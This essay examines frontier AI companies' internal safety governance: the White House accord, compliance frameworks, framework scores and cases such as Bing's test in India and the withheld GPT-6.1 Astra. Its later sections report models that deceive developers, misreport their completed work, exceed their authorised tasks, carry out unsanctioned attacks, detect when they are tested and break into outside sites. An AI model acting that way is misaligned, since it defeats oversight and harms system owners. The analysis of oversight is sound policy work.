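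The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

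1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
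4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems an obvious candidate for the board committee, although it belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't qualify, because its trustees are not a board committee. Google's committee would presumably come from Alphabet's board. If so, directors would gain a formal role in overseeing DeepMind's controls. They are not currently known to have one.

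The committee's duty to have problems fixed is the closest the accord comes to a power over releases, but a company could fix a problem while customers keep using the model. Mondaq's legal analysis *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not explain how the committee should work or what it must do if an auditor finds something serious. The accord also sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, and companies need not publish the audits.

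The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and no federal agency supervises it. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who test very different things, and both could announce that they had passed.

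The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time". Mondaq argues that this may be its main importance, because a legal duty to have working controls and independent tests would stay useful for longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. That seems right, but legislators would still have to answer the questions the accord avoids, especially who chooses and pays the auditor.

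The signatories have since agreed on some dates. They met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of the meeting. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

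On this schedule, the auditors arrive a month before the companies must have standards to audit. They could use that month to point out gaps in the drafts, though an auditor who helps write a company's standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

The administration may go further. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. The law firm also says that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and it sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

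### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with much more access than ordinary testers get. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which led to its November agreements with four organisations.

The published terms do not give these evaluators a vote on a release, a seat on a review body or the power to delay a launch. They can still influence a decision if their findings reach the people who make it. For example, if METR found a way around OpenAI's monitoring a week before a launch, the Safety Advisory Group could hardly call the safeguards sufficient without addressing it. But OpenAI has not promised that the group will see every finding before making a recommendation.

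The European Code would make it harder to ignore such findings quietly. A signatory must explain in its Model Report whether and how independent evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead. It must also include any available reports from evaluators who helped test the model, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no independent evaluator, it must justify that. These rules apply only to evaluators who meet the Code's definition of independence, and an organisation that relied on OpenAI for much of its income might not qualify.

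An embedded evaluator could also serve as the external auditor under the White House Accord, since the text allows for either. The two jobs overlap, because the evaluators at OpenAI have access to its monitoring systems as well as its models. Combining them would mean a company didn't have to explain its systems to two sets of outsiders, but a single organisation's blind spot would then affect both the tests of the model and the audit of the controls.

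### One framework or two

A company with a voluntary safety framework can use the same document to meet its legal duties or write a separate one. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which serves as its published framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework, while Google has kept to one document.

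OpenAI's compliance framework sets a lower threshold for disaster than its Preparedness Framework. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would count, though it would fall far short of the severe harm that the Preparedness Framework addresses. The compliance framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

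OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework, while the Safety Advisory Group has a larger role in revising the Preparedness Framework. The company promises to publish important changes to the compliance framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

There is a reasonable case for this separation. Legal definitions change slowly and depend on details such as training compute, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. With a separate document, safety staff can adopt a new threshold without waiting for lawyers to check it against two legal systems. They may also set more ambitious rules if a missed deadline can't lead to a fine. A cautious legal department might remove the best promises from a voluntary framework if all of them became enforceable.

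GovAI's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to avoid it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives some support to this view. It sets out a framework for an imaginary developer, with sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. It draws mainly on the European code, but also on California's law and existing company policies. One document can evidently cover all of this, although no regulator has had to judge whether METR's version would be enough.

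Separating the documents creates a more serious problem if the strictest rules end up in the one with less legal force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule on halting development of a Critical model, but the compliance framework does not. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, it could argue that it had still followed the framework it published under California's law. The attorney general might reply that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices and refers readers from one to the other for details of who decides on deployment. No court has ruled on this question.

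That argument doesn't arise for Google, which has a single document and is more clearly bound by all of it. But the document's governance section is short, which is what one would expect if lawyers had kept it vague because it is enforceable. OpenAI's compliance framework is hardly more detailed on governance.

A single document seems better for rules on who can approve or stop a release. Safety staff may need to revise a test for dangerous biology several times a year, but who makes the final decision should rarely change, so putting that in a legally binding text would reduce a company's flexibility only slightly. Thresholds and test methods could stay in a separate technical document that the company updates more often.

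## What the record shows

The public evidence on how well internal review works is one study comparing the written rules of 12 companies and a handful of cases that each show what happened to a particular model. The cases are more direct evidence, but they are a skewed sample because most became public through a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own announcement.

### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 companies that had kept a promise made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the chip maker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati company G42, and two smaller developers, Cohere and Magic. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published a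 framework.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. On each criterion, a framework gets 0 per cent if the company does not mention the subject, 25 if it gives limited information, 75 if it gives substantial detail, and 100 if there is almost no room for improvement. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

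The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. These low scores measure the companies against the practice of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. It is more useful to compare them with what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20. That governance gap is the widest of the four groups, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of it by borrowing methods from banks and nuclear operators.

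| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or below |
| Oversight body beyond the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People with a duty to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or below |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

Stelling and colleagues count three companies with a board-level risk committee, but their scores support only two, OpenAI and Naver, which each got 90 per cent. Anthropic, the third, got 25 per cent because its board received reports on models but had no designated risk committee. Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

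Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether a model may proceed. But seven scored 10 per cent or less for having anyone whose job includes challenging management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The researchers conclude that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board.

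The study grades documents, so a company's practices can be better or worse than its score. Google DeepMind lost marks when it stopped naming the Responsibility and Safety Council and two other bodies in its framework, although the council may have worked as before. xAI, by contrast, promised to share test results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

The scores also measure whether a commitment exists more than whether it is any good. OpenAI's 90 per cent for its board committee does not reflect that the committee has to ask for reports, or that the texts conflict on whether it can delay a release. Most of the researchers worked for SaferAI, a research organisation that helped to write the framework of G42, which came second on governance. They disclosed this connection and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

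AI Lab Watch, a site that rates developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch also counts safety research and model cards, which raise Google DeepMind's score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their frameworks since Stelling and colleagues scored them, and OpenAI has been rewriting its own, so the individual scores are going out of date. Judging by the newer documents, the general finding that chief executives face only weak challenge will probably hold for longer.

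### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI once shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law or outside promise required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before a company built it into a product. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured those risks and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran its own separate review of the finished product.

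By late 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the board's members in this account or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down (reprinted in The Lowdown Blog, 2024). As an example, he said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

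Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying in the NZ Herald's version of the article that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Some scepticism was reasonable after this flat denial, since the claim was only second-hand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it.

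There was already some evidence that Microsoft had tested an unusual chatbot in India. Fortune (2023) had found a 23 November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, and the post did not show which model Sydney ran on.

Microsoft later reversed its position. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, the company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The date is uncertain, because the Lowdown Blog's copy of the 2024 article already says that Shaw "initially" denied the claim, which suggests Microsoft had changed its answer by then. Either way, Kokotajlo was right about the model. The claim that Microsoft skipped the board still rests on the accounts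 of former insiders, though several of them have now made it.

Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. It also says OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, so the advice presumably came from lower-level staff. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

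The Deployment Safety Board's main problem here seems to have been that it had no way of its own to notice when a company was using a model without approval, and had to learn about it from complaints. A rule requiring approval does little if it relies on the company that wants to launch to submit the model for review. Microsoft might have regarded a small test as an experiment that fell outside the rule, which would be a reason to define "release" more carefully. But people in India were using the chatbot, and one of them got an upsetting answer.

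The wider launch went ahead in February 2023, again over objections. Business Today (2023), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. Users soon got insulting, dishonest and sulky replies from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited its responses. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the early launch, telling Axios that month that "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises companies for testing products on their users and quotes Mehdi as an example. His point holds for a chatbot that gives sulky replies, since Microsoft could fix it within months. It would be a poor argument for releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon, because one early user could do irreversible harm.

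### What OpenAI's directors heard about the board

A second complaint also involves the joint board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Courthouse News reported in 2026 that McCauley gave a similar account in recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, though she spoke of three variants of ChatGPT rather than enhancements to GPT-4.

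Both women were among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so they have a reason to make his conduct look bad. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had no part in the vote. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony is consistent with the directors' complaint but does not confirm it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors about three features.

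TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. If so, a breach of review procedure contributed to his dismissal about a year later. The directors had no lesser remedy that worked. They depended on the chief executive to tell them what the review body had decided, and once they doubted him, they could hardly rely on anything he had told them about safety. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to send the directors the documents themselves, which would have made this kind of misunderstanding much less likely.

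### The tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early trial of that framework, which set no minimum time for the tests. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had compressed the tests into one week to meet a launch date, and that some safety staff felt pressured to finish them quickly.

*Openai safety concerns agi* repeats two somewhat different answers that OpenAI gave the Post. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, while an unnamed representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the timeline.

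The Sun Journal carried a fuller account from an OpenAI representative. He had realised that time would be short and had spoken to Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human testers in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Staff also warned the newly formed Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to expect the results.

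The fallback was a good idea because reviewers need very strong evidence to cancel a launch but less to recommend last month's version. But it would have helped only if the tests found the problem within the week. OpenAI also set the date first and fitted the tests to it, so reviewers who wanted another week to look into an odd result would have had to ask for a delay or give up the newer model.

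The short testing led to no known disaster, and OpenAI's later system card rated GPT-4o medium risk overall, which was low enough for release under the rules. The case therefore shows that the reviewers were under pressure, but not that they reached the wrong answer. A week of testing may have been enough for GPT-4o. Testing so briefly would be riskier with a model like Astra, whose attack on a web browser took more than 29 hours in a single test.

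### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had already promised publicly, at the White House in 2023, to publish reports on significant new models, and at Seoul in 2024, to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. But Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in Google's own framework to publish test results.

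Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that Google considered the release experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety, including by trying to make it misbehave, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

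Google's defence depends on the word "experimental", much as Microsoft's might have in India. The label can fit a preview for a few hundred testers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to ordinary users from the start, so it could do whatever harm it was capable of before anyone outside Google had seen the evidence on its safety.

Outsiders can learn little about the internal review from the late report. The RSC and the people who approve launches may have had every test result before 25 March, as Doshi's statement implies, but then the company could easily have published a summary that day. The delay could mean that the company was slow to write up finished work or that it was still finishing it.

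### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not fully followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the results of its first compliance review alongside a new version of the policy. The company had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. In some tests, it could also have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

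The last of these matters most, because a test that underestimates a model can wrongly place it below a threshold, and no later step in the review will catch the mistake. A three-day delay is trivial unless the model changes during it. Anthropic said its models were far enough from the thresholds for the difference not to matter, which was plausible in 2024, but the same weakness in a test of a model close to a threshold could change the decision.

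The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. Version 2.1, from March 2025, requires a full assessment once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated, or sooner if the model becomes notably better at tests in risky subjects. Anthropic doubled the interval after missing a deadline, which invites suspicion, but there is a decent argument for the change. Testers who have to start again every three months have little time to improve their methods, and the review had found that those methods needed improvement.

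Version 2.1 also lets staff report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's rules on speaking up at 90 per cent and noted that the company also promised an outside review roughly once a year. That review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so reviewers would have caught the three-day delay but quite possibly missed the weak tests.

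Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but they are the kind a company can admit with little harm to itself. If the review had found that leadership overruled a warning about a dangerous model, the decision to publish would have been much harder, and Anthropic alone would have made it.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would have handled longer tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI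 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain's statement that OpenAI had to find the right line between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. An engineer who wants an agent to fix a program overnight would like it to keep trying after the first failure, but the same persistence becomes dangerous if the agent meets a locked system and looks for a way around the lock.

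It is unclear which rule OpenAI applied. These failures were in how the model behaved, which OpenAI's capability thresholds don't address because they concern what a model can do. But OpenAI had said of GPT-6 Astra that a model with Critical hacking ability needs protection against its own unauthorised actions. If GPT-6.1 was at least as capable, a tendency to exceed its permissions would have counted directly against its safeguards. OpenAI may instead have decided without using the Preparedness Framework, because the product was not good enough to sell.

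The reports also don't identify who made the decision. Rai, Mint and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attribute it to OpenAI and quote only Jain. None of them mentions the SAG, the leadership's formal decision or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the rules, the SAG should have advised and Altman or a delegate should have decided. The reports might quote Jain because her team's findings determined the decision, or only because she was the best person to explain them.

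OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest public example of a frontier developer giving up a planned launch because of its own tests. It also gave up less than it appears. OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before, and a spokesperson told reporters that more would follow soon. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for future versions while it works on the failings, so most of the investment is preserved.

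### Whether the company should decide

Defenders of internal review argue that insiders know more about a model than outsiders do. OpenAI's staff could study GPT-6.1 Astra for weeks before anyone outside had access to it, and they found faults, such as a false account of a finished task, that testers can detect only by comparing the model's report with the logs. They could also act at once, without a hearing or a court order. The companies can also point to times when they held back despite the commercial cost. OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, and Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. When current and former employees criticised OpenAI in 2024, the company answered that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", as Fortune (2024) reported.

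The critics' main argument is about incentives. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They demanded a right to warn the public (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). Their complaint was mainly about secrecy, and a company could address much of it by protecting staff who speak out and letting outsiders see more.

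Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to decide. He notes that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and that companies that are behind have even more reason to ignore a safety problem. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, since OpenAI created it.

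The reader and Jackson slightly misunderstand each other. They disagree about whether a company's approval should be enough to release a model. Under Jackson's scheme, OpenAI could still have refused to release GPT-6.1, and a regulator would have mattered only if OpenAI had decided to release it. A company's refusal, however admirable, is therefore weak evidence that its approval should be enough.

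The defenders' point about insiders' knowledge is strong, but it supports having insiders assess a model more than letting them make the decision. Medicines regulators rely heavily on trials that the manufacturer runs and pays for, but the regulators still decide whether to approve the drug. In India, insiders seem to have had the relevant knowledge. People at OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft, which had a search engine to promote, went ahead.

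People with inside knowledge can also miss things. GPT-6 Astra attacked none of the targets planted in OpenAI's tests, which helped to justify its release on 3 September. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson writes that it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the institute tested under different conditions. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off, according to The Next Web, and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. Still, a reviewer who had seen both results would have been less comfortable than one who had seen only OpenAI's, and OpenAI has not said whether the SAG saw the institute's results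 before the launch.

How quickly OpenAI responds to problems is harder to assess. Its safety staff caught the faults in GPT-6.1 before the launch date. But in the training incident of 20 September, which involved a different model, OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint. A rule it had announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to either show that an alarm was false or pause the activity. Staff may have contained the agent before they stopped the run, or concluded that the rule did not cover this alarm. If neither is true, OpenAI broke its own rule within weeks of writing it, even though no product launch was at stake and a person was already looking at the alert.

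That incident also shows that a good release decision does not prevent harm from systems a company has not released. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health statistics site were not products that OpenAI had shipped. Some critics want a regulator to approve releases, but a regulator that first sees a model shortly before launch would not have prevented either break-in.

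Governments would be flawed judges too. They would need to hire people who could earn far more at the companies, and a government that sees AI as a contest with a rival country might want a risky model released, or might want it for itself. But Jackson's case does not depend on governments being wiser than OpenAI, because a second decision-maker with different interests helps as long as it makes different mistakes.

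The cases cannot show how often either side is right, because of how they came to light.

| Case | How the public learned of it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in India | A former employee spoke to a newspaper | About a year and a half |
| Three changes to GPT-4, one approved | Journalism and testimony about former directors' experience | More than two years |
| Short testing of GPT-4o | A newspaper investigation | About two months |
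| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report | Anyone could see that it was missing | Immediately |
| Anthropic's late and weak tests | The company published its own review | Up to about a year |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The company announced its decision | Before the planned launch |

A company has an incentive to announce a refusal that makes it look responsible, and former employees mostly go to the press about failures. Ordinary reviews fall into neither category and leave no public trace. Suppose that last year a review body made ten teams repair a safeguard before launch, and the chief executive overrode it on two other models. If nobody talks, the public sees only 12 launches, just as it would if the body had approved every model without reading the reports or the chief executive had overridden it every time.

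Neither the absence of known disasters, which defenders sometimes cite, nor the scarcity of known refusals, which critics cite, reliably shows whether these bodies do effective work out of public view. So far, none of the three companies has published a yearly count of how many models each body reviewed, how often it asked for changes and how often the leadership rejected its advice. Such a count would help a good deal and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.
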